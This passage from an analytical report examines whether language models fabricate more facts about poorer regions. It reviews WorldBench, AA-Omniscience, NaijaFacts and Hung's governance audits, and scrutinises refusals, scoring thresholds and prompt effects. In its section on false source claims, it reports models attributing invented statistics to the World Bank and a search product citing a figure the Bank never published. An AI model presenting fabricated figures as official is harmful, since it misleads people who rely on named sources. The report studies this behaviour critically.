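| P(wrong given attempt) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Fabrication rate per question | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Fabrication rate when not correct | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Out of 100 questions about little-known names, the model answers only 20 and gets 18 of them wrong. For half-known names, it answers 80 and gets 40 wrong. Fabrication more than doubles, even though the share of questions it answers correctly rises from 2% to 40%. For well-known names, the model answers almost everything and gets only about 5 wrong.

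The pattern depends on the denominator, as it did with the two invented regions. As names become better known, fabrications fall from 90% to 5% of attempted answers, but rise from 18% to 71% of the questions the model doesn't answer correctly. As a share of all questions, they rise and then fall.

The peak disappears if the model attempts every question. P(attempt) is then 1 in every column, and the fabrication rates per question become 0.90, 0.50 and 0.05 if the extra answers are wrong as often as the others. They would probably be wrong more often, since the model would otherwise have refused those questions. But even if every extra answer were false, the rates would be 0.98, 0.60 and 0.07, which still fall steadily as names become better known. A prompt that discourages refusals, like the one Moayeri and colleagues used, has much the same effect.

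A better-covered region has more fabrication per question only if attempts grow by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. In the example, attempts quadruple between little-known and half-known names, while the error rate falls by less than half. If a model already attempted 90% of questions about the less-covered region, attempts could grow by at most a ninth. The better-covered region would then have less fabrication if its error rate were more than 10% lower. The mechanism can therefore reverse the expected regional gap only in models that refuse a substantial share of questions about less-covered regions.

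The kind of name in a question also matters. Towns, judges and local companies range from famous to almost absent in training text, so a model may refuse many questions about them in one region and few in another. But a model may well recognise every country, since even Luxembourg appears 6.8 million times in the training text of OLMo-2. If recognising the name were all that mattered, the model would attempt questions about all countries at a similar rate and fabricate more about those whose facts it had learned less well. For it to fabricate more about well-covered countries, the recognition signal would have to vary among familiar names too, or reflect the topic as well as the country. Activity was weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, which suggests that the signal does vary in strength, but Lindsey and colleagues didn't test this with places.

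### How often current models refuse

The AA-Omniscience benchmark shows that models differ greatly in the share of questions they refuse. Jackson and colleagues designed it to test both how much models can recall and whether they recognise gaps in their knowledge. The original edition had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The current edition, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy, so most models now score lower. Artificial Analysis reports results by subject rather than by country, so they can show differences between models but not between regions.

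Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate is the fabrication rate when not correct, with partly correct answers included in the denominator. On the current edition, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. The benchmark also has a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and does not penalise refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

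Fable 5.1 answers 68% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 46, so it gives false answers to about 22% of all questions, or roughly 69% of those it doesn't get right. Based on its net score and hallucination rate, Carbon answers about 59% correctly and 5% falsely. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more correct answers than Carbon and 17 more false ones.

Fable 5.1 is very accurate but rarely declines to answer. On the previous edition, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it attempted 93.4% of questions, compared with 87.8% for Claude Opus 5. It did not give a fully correct answer to about 33 of every 100 questions, but it declined only about 7. About 25.5% of its attempts were wrong, so the formula gives a fabrication rate per question of 0.934 × 0.255 = 0.238. If it attempted questions about every region at a similar rate, it would fabricate more about the regions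 where it was less accurate.

Greater knowledge doesn't consistently make a model refuse more or less often. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, while Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set a new record for accuracy but had a higher hallucination rate than other leading models (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was slightly more accurate and had a still higher hallucination rate, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026).

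The trend reversed two months later, in September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 points. At 92%, a model gives a false answer to almost every question it doesn't get right, so regional gaps in fabrication would closely follow gaps in accuracy. At 51%, nearly half of those questions end in a refusal or a partly correct answer, so the two gaps could differ. A regional audit of GPT-5.6 Sol in August could therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same audit of GPT-6 Astra a month later.

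## Tests against World Bank statistics

The World Bank publishes the same statistics for almost every country, so researchers can ask a model the same question about some 200 places and check every answer. Moayeri and colleagues did this with WorldBench, which they ran on 20 models released in 2023. The models very consistently made larger errors about poorer countries. These errors may or may not be evidence of more fabrication, depending on how the team scored answers and handled refusals.

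### How WorldBench works

The questions cover 11 statistics: population, GDP, GDP per employed person, unemployment, education spending, maternal mortality, women's share of seats in parliament, access to electricity, farmland, carbon dioxide emissions per person and the renewable share of energy use. The World Bank had figures for about 202 countries per statistic, which gave 2,225 questions for each model and 44,500 across all models.

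Fifteen of the models were open, with at most 14 billion parameters, such as Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen. The other five were commercial: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Gemini and two versions of Cohere's Command. One of the Command versions could search the web, so it wasn't relying only on its training data.

Each prompt contained an instruction to give only the number, a worked example about Switzerland, and the question itself. Software then extracted a number from the reply, and Moayeri and colleagues compared it with the average of the World Bank's figures for 2020 to 2022. They scored the difference as

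error = |a − b| / max(a, b)

where a is the model's answer and b is the World Bank's figure. An exact answer scores 0. If the true value is 100, answers of 50 and 200 both score 0.5, and an answer ten times too high or too low scores 0.9. The score can't exceed 1, so a few absurd answers can't dominate an average.

### Larger errors for poorer countries

Across all models and statistics, the mean error was 0.316 for North America, 0.321 for Europe and Central Asia, and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa. It rose from 0.346 for high-income countries to 0.480 for low-income ones. The 15 countries with the smallest errors were all high-income, 13 of them European, while the 15 with the largest errors were all low-income. The highest country averages were nearly three times the lowest.

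Moayeri and colleagues also published a fuller breakdown for 19 of the models, leaving out GPT-4 to save money:

| Group | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.325 | 0.190 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 0.331 | 0.227 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 0.390 | 0.326 |
| South Asia | 0.425 | 0.363 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.429 | 0.373 |
| East Asia and Pacific | 0.439 | 0.394 |
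| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.475 | 0.462 |
| High income | 0.356 | 0.250 |
| Upper middle income | 0.393 | 0.326 |
| Lower middle income | 0.444 | 0.405 |
| Low income | 0.497 | 0.498 |

The gaps are wider in the medians. Sub-Saharan Africa's median error is 2.4 times North America's, while its mean error is only about 1.5 times as high. The team attributes this to outliers such as Bermuda, which raises the North American mean.

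The pattern held for individual models too. The average error differed by at least 0.1 between the best and worst regions in all 20 models, and between the best and worst income groups in 16. High-income countries had the smallest errors in 19 models, and low-income countries had the largest in 18. When the team sorted countries into random groups, the gaps were nearly always much smaller. The order of the groups was similar across the 11 statistics.

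However, the results from the 20 models are not independent. Eight of the models are versions of Llama 2 or were built from it, and four are versions of Qwen. Models in the same family share most of their training text, so they probably share its gaps.

### Error size and fabrication

Moayeri and colleagues obtained a usable number from 88.9% of the replies and excluded the rest. They checked 450 of the excluded replies by hand and found that 85% contained no usable answer. Some of these were refusals and others were blank or garbled, but the team didn't report how many of each kind there were or which countries they concerned.

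WorldBench therefore measures the size of a model's errors when it attempts an answer, which differs from all three fabrication rates. A mean error of 0.4 could come from 100 answers that are each off by 0.4, or from 50 exact answers and 50 that are off by 0.8. Under a rule like Hung's, which accepts numbers within 10% of the truth, all 100 answers would be fabrications in the first case and 50 in the second.

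The medians suggest that errors were common everywhere. Even for North America, the best-known region, the median error was 0.19, so most answers would probably fail a 10% error threshold. Part of the regional gap is therefore between wrong answers and very wrong ones. The regions could differ much less in how often the models were wrong than in how large the errors were.

Excluding refusals probably matters less here than it would with current models. These models attempted about nine in ten questions on average, so refusals could do little to offset a regional difference in errors. But one or two of the 20 models could have refused often without changing the average much, and the result could be different for them.

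The team also asked each question five times to look for signs of guessing, since a model that has learned a figure should repeat it. Answers tended to vary more for countries with larger errors. The correlation between variation and error was 0.75 for population and between 0.3 and 0.4 for most other statistics, but about zero for GDP per employed person. Varying answers are therefore a useful but unreliable sign of guessing. The team didn't compare this variation across regions.

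### Small true values

Relative error penalises mistakes about small numbers heavily. If a country emits 0.1 tonnes of CO2 per person and a model answers 0.2, the error is 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5. If another country emits 15 tonnes and the model answers 15.1, the error is 0.1 ÷ 15.1, or less than 0.01. Both answers are off by 0.1 tonnes, but the first answer's relative error is about 75 times as large.

Poor countries usually have low emissions per person, so this inflates their errors. Moayeri and colleagues identify CO2 emissions, renewable energy and unemployment as the three statistics driving the regional gap. Some of the apparent lack of knowledge about poor countries therefore probably comes from the scoring.

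The effect is reversed for maternal mortality, because rich countries often have fewer than 10 deaths per 100,000 births. An answer of 8 where the truth is 4 gets an error of 0.5, while an answer of 504 where the truth is 500 gets an error of less than 0.01. Small values therefore can't explain the whole gap, but the team didn't report results on a scale that would show how much of it they explain.

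Access to electricity is also easier to guess for rich countries, because nearly everyone there has it, so a low error doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned the figure. A model that answered 100% for every country would be almost perfect for Europe but would have an error of 0.5 for a country where half the population has electricity.

A fabrication rule based on percentages has the same weakness. With a 10% tolerance and a true value of 0.1 tonnes, only answers from 0.09 to 0.11 count as accurate. An answer of 0.2 counts as a fabrication, even though it correctly places the country among the world's lowest emitters.

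There is some evidence that the gap doesn't depend on measuring relative error. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate* (2026) measured error as the plain difference between a prediction and the true value. Predictions were still less accurate for countries with a lower GDP per person, and GDP per person accounted for 11% to 27% of the variation in error. But the models were predicting public opinion in each country, which is a different task from recalling a published statistic.

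### The Swiss example in the prompt

The worked example in the prompt seems to have had a larger effect than Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge. To check whether it mattered, they repeated the test on the open models with Colombia and then Mali in place of Switzerland. The mean errors were:

| | Switzerland | Colombia | Mali |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.346 | 0.356 | 0.379 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.515 | 0.485 | 0.466 |
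| Gap between these regions | 0.169 | 0.129 | 0.087 |
| High income | 0.382 | 0.388 | 0.412 |
| Low income | 0.537 | 0.517 | 0.479 |
| Gap between these income groups | 0.155 | 0.129 | 0.067 |

By these figures, the gap fell by about half with Mali, though the team describes it as slightly smaller. Sub-Saharan Africa also no longer had the largest mean error, as the Middle East and North Africa (0.482) and East Asia and Pacific (0.472) were both higher. The gaps between medians shrank somewhat less, by a third between North America and Sub-Saharan Africa and by half between high- and low-income countries.

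A likely explanation is that a model without the right figure stays close to the one in the prompt's example. Swiss values are a reasonable guess for Denmark but a poor one for Chad, and the reverse is true of Mali's. If so, WorldBench's main results partly measure how much each country resembles Switzerland. They also understate how often models guess about rich countries, since a guess close to the truth looks like knowledge. But errors were smallest for North America and Europe even with the Malian example, so the prompt can't explain the whole gap.

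The standard question was also ambiguous because it didn't specify a year, and 13 of the 20 models came closest to the figures for 2021. When the team specified a year, the mean error was still higher for Sub-Saharan Africa than for North America. The gap narrowed when they asked for 2021 (0.440 against 0.336) and widened when they asked for 2016 (0.475 against 0.302).

### Wealth and size as explanations

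Moayeri and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a country's GDP and the models' error about it (−0.19). The correlation with population was also weak (−0.14), and GDP per employed person had the strongest relationship (−0.40). If large economies appear more often in training text, and models make smaller errors about countries that appear more often, errors should fall more clearly as GDP rises.

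These figures are weaker evidence against the training-text explanation than they appear. A standard correlation measures how closely data fit a straight line, but the OLMo experiments suggest that recall improves by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in repetition. Suppose that five countries have GDPs of $1 billion, $10 billion, $100 billion, $1 trillion and $10 trillion, and errors of 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. GDP predicts the error perfectly, but the correlation is only −0.76 because the largest economy dominates the calculation. With 200 countries, most of them small, the correlation could be much closer to zero.

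The team also calculated a separate correlation for each model and statistic, then averaged them. Each correlation therefore used only one answer per country, so chance errors would have weakened the relationship further. They conclude that their correlations don't explain much and leave the cause to future research. A better test would compare errors with how often each fact appears in the training text, but this is possible only for fully open models.

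### False claims about the source

The prompt asked for only a number, but some models added a source. They mentioned the World Bank in 650 answers, about 1.5% of the total. Moayeri and colleagues checked these answers against the Bank's own data and found a mean error of 0.465. These answers were no more accurate than those without a source. One was off by almost exactly a factor of ten.

These are among the clearest fabrications in the study, because the model presented a false figure as an official one. They show that a named source is no reason to trust a figure, but the mean error doesn't show how many of the 650 were false. The team also didn't break the 650 down by region, so the result doesn't show whether models invent sources more often for poor countries.

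A commercial product made the same kind of mistake more recently. For the World Bank's *Fostering AI-Readiness and Responsible Redistribution of Official Statistics* (2025), staff asked Google for the youth unemployment rates of Indonesia and Thailand. One AI-generated answer attributed a rate of 16.3% for Indonesia to the Bank. The Bank's database listed 13.1% for 2023 and didn't contain the 16.3% figure. Staff submitted the same query three times within 15 minutes and got three different answers. This demonstration used a single question, so it can't show how common such errors are.

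### Ratings of places

In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) asked five models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B, for ratings of places around the world rather than exact figures. Each prompt gave a place's coordinates, address and surroundings, and the model rated the place from 0.0 to 9.9 on a topic such as population density, relative to all other inhabited places.

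The team compared the models' rankings of places with the true rankings on six factual topics. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, reached 0.89 for average temperature and 0.85 for infant mortality. The remaining errors followed regional patterns that the team calls systematic but not severe. For example, models ranked places in Africa and India too low for population density, and places in South and Southeast Asia too low for infant mortality.

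These errors don't necessarily mean that the models lacked the facts. Manvi and colleagues note that the same models could state the population of these areas when asked for it. A rating on a ten-point scale is also an estimate, so a wrong rating is not a fabrication in the sense of stating a specific false fact.

The study's better-known finding comes from asking models how attractive, moral, intelligent, likeable and hard-working the residents of each place were. Models tended to give lower ratings to places with worse infant survival, including most of Africa, with correlations of up to 0.70. These ratings can show prejudice, but they can't be counted as accurate or fabricated because there is no true value for how moral a city's residents are.

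Here too, the prompt affected how many places the models rated. An earlier version without an introduction to the task produced very few answers, so the team added three sentences of instructions to reduce refusals.

### Tests on newer models

No one appears to have rerun WorldBench on models from 2025 or 2026, but smaller tests show that country statistics remain difficult for them. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) report in *StatGPT*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, that chatbots often produce plausible but incorrect official figures. In one experiment, they asked ChatGPT for the growth rates of the G7, a group of seven large, rich economies, from 2018 to 2025. According to Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026), a blog post about the paper, ChatGPT was correct 34% of the time when the team repeated the request within one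 conversation and 17% when they started a new conversation for each request.

Poor recall of statistics is therefore not confined to poor countries. The IMF team asked for figures from the latest edition of a report that regularly revises them, so some of the wrong answers may have been correct in an earlier edition. The team tested only rich economies, so it had no poorer ones to compare them with and could not measure a regional gap.

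NaijaFacts does compare countries. Afolabi and colleagues tested eight models, including three leading 2026 models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. In English, these three answered 66% to 79% of the British and American questions correctly, but only 28% or 29% of the Nigerian ones. Their gap was wider than the 30-point average for all eight models, so greater overall capability has not closed it.

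Each country had the same questions, but the answers came from different sources. Of the 100 Nigerian answers, 81 came from a single report on a 2024 health survey, so a model that had not been trained on this report would do badly on most of the Nigerian questions. Afolabi and colleagues argue that recent publication isn't the problem, because models did no better on questions from Nigeria's 2006 census. But there were only three of those questions, which is too few to be conclusive.

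They also tested Claude Opus 5 on all 54 African countries, using statistics from the World Bank and from the international programme behind the Nigerian health survey. It answered 26% of 5,358 statistical questions correctly, compared with 96% of questions about culture and 98% of those about politics. It evidently recognised these countries and could name their capitals and leaders, but could not reliably give their fertility rates. In such cases, recognising a name could stop the model from declining to answer, even though it can't supply the fact.

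The team suggests that the format of the data makes it hard for models to recall. Official statistics are mostly in tables inside PDF reports, while models learn mainly from ordinary prose. This would affect statistics for any country, which fits the IMF results. But the format doesn't explain why the same models did so much better on British and American figures, unless journalists and other writers repeat those figures in prose more often.

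Within Africa, wealth did not reliably predict accuracy. Across all three kinds of question, Claude Opus 5 scored 29% for Seychelles, one of the continent's richest countries per person, and 46% for Burundi, one of the poorest. Each score is based on only about 120 questions, so small differences between countries could be chance, but a gap this large is unlikely to be. In WorldBench, by contrast, the countries with the largest errors were all low-income.

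Afolabi and colleagues marked refusals as wrong, but their results still allow a rough estimate of fabrication. GPT-5.6 failed 72 of the 100 Nigerian questions in English and at most 34 of the British or American ones. Even if all 34 failures were fabrications, the model fabricated more about Nigeria than about the other two countries unless it refused at least 38 Nigerian questions. That many refusals seems unlikely, because the prompt called for only the answer and included no option to decline. On the AA-Omniscience benchmark, which encourages models to abstain, the same model gave a false answer to 92% of the questions it didn't get right.

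This estimate suggests that GPT-5.6 fabricated more per question about Nigeria, but it covers only one model, one prompt and three countries. The team has released every model's answers, so other researchers could count the fabrications instead of estimating them. Hung counted refusals and fabrications separately in a test on governance statistics and found more fabrication for the Global North.

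## Tests that found more fabrication for the Global North

In June 2026, Hung found more fabrication for the Global North, contrary to the WorldBench and NaijaFacts results. He asked four models about AI governance, a term he uses broadly to cover AI laws, research output, patents, digital skills and computing power. In February, he had asked one small model similar questions but had not checked whether its answers were true.

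### The February audit

*Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) tested Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta. It asked the model for eight statistics, such as granted AI patents, private investment in AI and the size of the AI workforce, for each of 213 countries and territories. All 1,704 questions were about 2025.

The model refused 44.0% of the questions outright. It gave a number or other specific fact in 11.4% of its answers and discussed the subject without giving one in 43.8%. In most of the rest it objected to the question, for example by pointing out that Afghanistan is a country and not a computing entity.

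Meta released Llama-3 8B in April 2024, so the model could not have learned any final figures for 2025. It should have refused to answer for every country, and the roughly 194 figures it gave were guesses, forecasts or older values presented as current. Hung labelled these answers "factual" because of their form, without checking them against the true values. If all were false, the fabrication rate per question was 11.4%, but the audit can't show how that rate differed between regions.

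It does show where the model refused most. Of the 30 places with the highest refusal rates, ten are in Sub-Saharan Africa and eight are in Latin America and the Caribbean. None is a large, rich country. The list includes Bermuda, the Cayman Islands, the Faroe Islands and Brunei, which are rich but small, so obscurity may matter as much as poverty. This fits the idea that models refuse more readily when they don't recognise a name.

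The ranking is also noisy. Each country had only eight questions, so one extra refusal raised its rate by 12.5 percentage points. Angola is among both the 30 places with the most refusals and the 20 with the most "factual" answers. The list of 20 includes Laos and Madagascar as well as Australia, Spain and Saudi Arabia, and it omits the United States, China and the United Kingdom. This gives little support to Hung's conclusion that the model's technical knowledge is concentrated in richer regions.

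### The June audit

Reviewers had criticised the February study for asking about a year that came after the model's training, sorting answers too coarsely and testing only one small model. For the second audit, Hung chose four much larger models with published weights: Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 3 from France, and two Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.

He took the true values from the Global AI Dataset, which he had compiled from 11 sources and published on Harvard Dataverse, a public data archive. He selected 18 statistics and six years between 2010 and 2023. The dataset had values for about 2,990 combinations of country, statistic and year. He asked about each combination in three ways: directly, in comparison with the regional average, and as part of a policy analysis. This gave 8,970 questions per model and 35,880 answers in total.

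The models fabricated 71.8% of the answers and got 27.4% right. Another 0.5% were about the wrong country, year or statistic, and 0.4% were vague. Fewer than 0.1% were refusals. The wording made some difference, with 75.9% fabricated in reply to direct questions and 67.0% in reply to comparisons. All four models were more accurate about the Global South:

| Model | Accuracy, Global North | Accuracy, Global South | Fabrication rate per question, all countries |
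|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 29.7% | 44.5% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.1% | 37.2% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.6% | 30.6% | 73.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 15.9% | 85.1% |

The two Chinese models fabricated 77.2% of their answers about the North and 65.2% of those about the South, compared with 78.8% and 68.8% for the two Western models. The gap was two points wider for the Chinese models, but Hung considers this difference too uncertain to show that a developer's home country matters. Afolabi and colleagues found no home advantage either. Of the three American models they tested, two scored 1 and 7 points higher on American questions than on British ones, and the third scored 8 points lower.

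By continent, accuracy was highest for Africa (35.1%), followed by the Americas (30.2%), Asia (28.1%), Europe (24.4%) and Oceania (23.5%). Hung abbreviates verified accuracy as "VF" and fabrication as "HF", so reading "VF" as a fabrication rate would reverse the result.

He also estimated odds ratios with a regression that accounted for differences between language models, years and broad themes. The odds of fabrication for Africa were 0.52 times those for Europe, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.38 to 0.71. If a model fabricated 75% of its answers about Europe, this ratio would mean about 61% for Africa. The odds were also lower for the Americas (0.66), while the results for Asia and Oceania were compatible with no difference from Europe.

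### Why refusals can't explain the result

The models almost never refused to answer, so more frequent refusals for poorer countries can't explain this pattern. They fabricated answers to 71.8% of all questions and 72.4% of the questions they attempted. When they were not correct, they fabricated about 99% of the time. The test therefore in effect measured accuracy, which was lower for the North.

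The scoring software may have missed some refusals. It compared any answer containing a number with the true value, and Hung doesn't explain how it chose between several numbers or ignored irrelevant ones. If a model replied that it had no data for 2019, the software could have treated 2019 as the answer. Hung describes a manual check of 5% of the classifications but doesn't report the results. Missed refusals would make the fabrication rates too high, but they wouldn't explain why accuracy was higher for the South.

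Refusals fell from 44.0% in February to almost none in June. Hung attributes the fall to the larger models, but changes to the questions may also have contributed. In June, he no longer asked about a year the models couldn't know about, and he asked for a specific number if the information was available. The AA-Omniscience results show that large models can refuse many questions when the prompt encourages refusal.

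### The 10% threshold

Hung suggests two reasons for the reversed pattern. The first is his 10% threshold for accurate answers, which he argues favours countries with small values. In his example, an answer of 40 AI publications for a poor country passes if the true number is 44, while an answer of 12,000 for the United States fails if the true number is 15,000.

The example doesn't support the argument, because the first answer is off by 9% and the second by 20%. An answer of 13,650 for the United States would also be off by 9% and would pass. If percentage errors are the same size for all countries, the rule treats large and small values alike.

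For whole numbers, the rule is stricter when values are small. If the true number is 44, it accepts the nine answers from 40 to 48. If the true number is 12, it accepts only 11, 12 and 13, and below 10 it accepts only the exact number. Poorer countries tend to have fewer publications and patents, so the rule works against them, much as WorldBench's relative errors did for statistics with small values.

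Small counts can still be easier to guess, despite the stricter threshold, because there are fewer plausible answers. Suppose a model knows only that a country passed between zero and four AI laws. If it picks one of the five numbers at random, it has a 20% chance of being right. If it knows only that another country produced between 5,000 and 30,000 publications, and the true number is 15,000, a random guess within that range has about a 12% chance of being accepted, since the accepted answers run from 13,500 to 16,500.

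Neither effect can explain all of the test's results. Only six of the 18 statistics are counts or totals: publications, patents, laws, mentions in parliament, computing power and the size of AI models. The other 12 are percentages, scores and a yes-or-no question, which don't automatically grow with a country's wealth or size.

### Questions about computing power

The second explanation is that the dataset contains harder questions about the North. Hung points to two statistics, the computing power used to train a country's AI models and the total number of parameters in those models. Both exist for only about two dozen countries. The four models got 1.8% of these questions right on average, and Llama 4 Maverick got none.

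There were only 342 such questions per model, out of 8,970. To see how much they could matter, assume that all of them were about the North and that 98.2% of the answers were fabricated. Averaged over the Western and Chinese models, the fabrication rate was 78.0% for the North and 67.0% for the South, a gap of 11 points. The effect of removing the 342 questions depends on how many of all the questions were about the North:

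| Northern share of all questions | Computing questions as a share of Northern ones | Northern fabrication rate without them | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12.7% | 75.1% | 8.1 points |
| 40% | 9.5% | 75.9% | 8.9 points |
| 43% | 8.9% | 76.0% | 9.0 points |

Hung doesn't report what share of the questions were about the North, but his results imply about 43%. The two Chinese models fabricated 77.2% of their answers about the North, 65.2% about the South and 70.4% overall, which is possible only with that share. The Western models' rates imply the same share. The computing questions therefore explain about two percentage points of the gap, or three at most, and even less if some of them were about China, India or other countries outside the North.

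### Other differences in the questions

Five other statistics could affect the comparison more because they come from surveys or education data that mainly cover members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They are the shares of women among computer science graduates at two levels, the share of businesses that analyse big data, and two measures of security breaches. If the dataset had a value for every listed country and year, these statistics would supply about half of the Northern questions and hardly any Southern ones.

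It isn't clear whether this made the Northern questions harder. The odds of fabrication were higher for security breaches than for research and patent statistics (an odds ratio of 1.59) and lower for women's share of graduates (0.75), but both estimates are too uncertain to establish a difference.

The regression already makes some allowance for the mix of questions. It assigns each statistic to one of eight themes and adjusts for how difficult each theme is. Africa's odds ratio remained at 0.52 after this adjustment. The unadjusted accuracy rates for Africa and Europe give a ratio of about 0.60, so the gap did not shrink. (The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because allowing for differences between individual countries tends to move an odds ratio further from 1.)

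This is fairly strong evidence against the computing explanation, since the two computing statistics are the only ones in their theme. But adjusting for themes can't correct for differences between statistics in the same theme. The Adoption theme, for instance, combines a World Bank index of government technology for 198 countries with the big data survey for 34. If the survey questions are harder, Europe will still look worse than Africa within that theme. Comparing countries on one statistic and year at a time would avoid this.

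Research on social norms shows how much such an adjustment can change a result. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared four models' estimates with people's ratings of everyday behaviour in 150 scenarios. After removing each society's average offset, the study found smaller errors for more developed societies, with correlations of −0.52 to −0.77. But these societies also tended to have more typical norms and ratings that differed more between scenarios, both of which were associated with smaller errors. Adjusting for these two properties removed most of the gap, and in some cases all of it.

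### Questions with an easy default answer

A third possible explanation is that some questions have a single answer that is right for most poorer countries, much as 100% was a safe guess for rich countries' access to electricity in WorldBench. Researchers can check for this with a constant-guess baseline, which is the accuracy of a program that gives the same answer for every country.

The number of AI laws is the clearest case. The dataset takes this statistic from a series of reports by Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. One edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), covers laws that mention artificial intelligence in 128 countries. Only 15 of them passed such a law in 2023, and 32 had done so since 2016. The June audit included values for 124 countries, so most of those values must be zero.

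| Statistic | Constant answer | Share of countries for which it is right |
|---|---|---|
| AI laws passed in 2023 | 0 | 88% |
| AI laws passed since 2016 | 0 | 75% |
| Mentions of AI in parliament in 2023 | 0 | 40% |

Of the 15 countries that passed a law in 2023, 11 are European, and the others are the United States, South Korea, Argentina and Kazakhstan. If 50 of the 124 countries in the audit are in the North, and only Argentina and Kazakhstan among the 15 are in the South, a program that always answered zero would be right for 74% of the Northern countries and 97% of the Southern ones. The South would have a 23-point advantage even though the program used no information about any country.

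However, only about 4% of the questions ask for this statistic. If all four models had always answered zero, these questions would account for about one of the 11 points. Even if the models had been right about every Southern country and wrong about every Northern one, these questions would account for only about four.

The other statistic in the same theme, whether a country has published a national AI strategy, probably has the opposite default. It covers 35 countries in 2019 and 2022. Stanford HAI counts 24 countries that released a strategy in 2019 and six in 2022. The similar total of 30 suggests that the dataset lists countries in the year they published a strategy, which would make "yes" nearly always right. The 2019 list includes Sierra Leone, Bangladesh and Egypt as well as the United States and Japan, so this default would help both groups of countries.

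If so, a program that always answered zero for laws and "yes" for strategies would get at least 80% of the questions in this theme right. The four models averaged 42.2%, and the best reached 54.2%. The models can't have given those answers consistently, unless the software often marked a correct zero as wrong. Hung doesn't explain how it handled a true value of zero or an answer such as "none".

Default answers could matter more for publications, citation scores and patents, because these three statistics make up between 43% and 69% of all the questions, a range based on the number of countries and years available for each. Many poor countries have few AI patents, so a model could be right fairly often by giving a low number. Calculating how often would require the distribution of the true values.

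The public dataset would allow a direct test without new answers from the models. For each statistic and year, a researcher could find the single answer that fits the most countries and score it separately for the North and the South. If this baseline had a gap of about 11 points, the audit would not be evidence that the models know more about the South. If it had no gap, the reversed pattern would be much harder to dismiss. Nobody appears to have published this test, a replication of the June audit or a detailed reply to it.

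### Unclear years

Some of the answers marked as fabrications may have been correct for a different period. The audit labels the number of AI laws as a figure for 2023, but it isn't clear whether it counts only laws passed that year or all laws passed by then. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2024* (2025), a chart that also uses Stanford's data, is titled as a total over several years but lists its date range as only 2023. A similar label could have carried over into the Global AI Dataset.

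For countries that have passed AI laws, the annual and cumulative counts differ widely. According to Stanford HAI, the United States passed 23 such laws between 2016 and 2023, one of them in 2023. Belgium passed 12 over the same period, including 5 in 2023, and Portugal passed 15, including 2 in 2023. If the dataset contained the cumulative count, a model that gave the correct annual count for any of these countries would be marked wrong. For the 96 countries that had passed no such law, both counts are zero.

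The figures for mentions of AI in parliament have a similar problem. The audit's list of statistics describes them as the annual numbers for 2022 but gives 2023 as the year. Across the 80 countries Stanford HAI examined, mentions rose from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023, so using the wrong year would often put an answer outside the 10% limit. The United Kingdom, the United States and Australia had the most mentions in 2023, and 32 countries had none.

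Both ambiguities would mainly penalise countries with a lot of AI legislation or debate, many of which are rich. Together, the two statistics account for only about 7% of the questions, so they can't explain the whole gap. But they show that a fixed set of "true" values can contain errors that favour one group of countries.

### The same models on matched questions

In NaijaFacts, Afolabi and colleagues also tested Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-235B. The models answered 17% and 18% of the Nigerian questions correctly in English, whereas in the June audit they were right about the Global South 44.5% and 30.6% of the time.

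The two models are among the five weakest of the eight tested in NaijaFacts. The published averages imply that these five answered at least 31% of the British and American questions correctly on average, compared with 15% of the Nigerian ones. The usual gap therefore isn't limited to the strongest commercial models.

NaijaFacts has matching questions for all three countries, so the mix of questions can't differ between them as it does in the June audit. Nigeria doesn't represent the whole Global South, but the comparison suggests that Hung's questions and scoring explain the reversed pattern more than his choice of models does.

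### Other reversed results

At least one other study found that a model did better on questions about Africa. In *Around the World in 24 Hours*, Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher (2025) tested eight open models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families by giving them the date and time in one city and asking for the time in another. The questions covered 289 places in 217 countries.

The best model, Llama 3 70B, answered 56.1% of these questions correctly. It did best on questions involving African countries, also did well on South America and the area around Russia, and did significantly worse on North America and Oceania. When Holtermann and colleagues asked for the time several hours later in the other city, its overall accuracy fell to 33.4%.

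Daylight saving time is a likely reason for the regional pattern, because it makes the correct answer depend on the date. Most African countries, Russia and much of South America keep the same time all year, while most of the United States and Canada change their clocks twice a year. A model that knows only a city's standard time will usually be right about Nairobi but wrong about New York for more than half the year.

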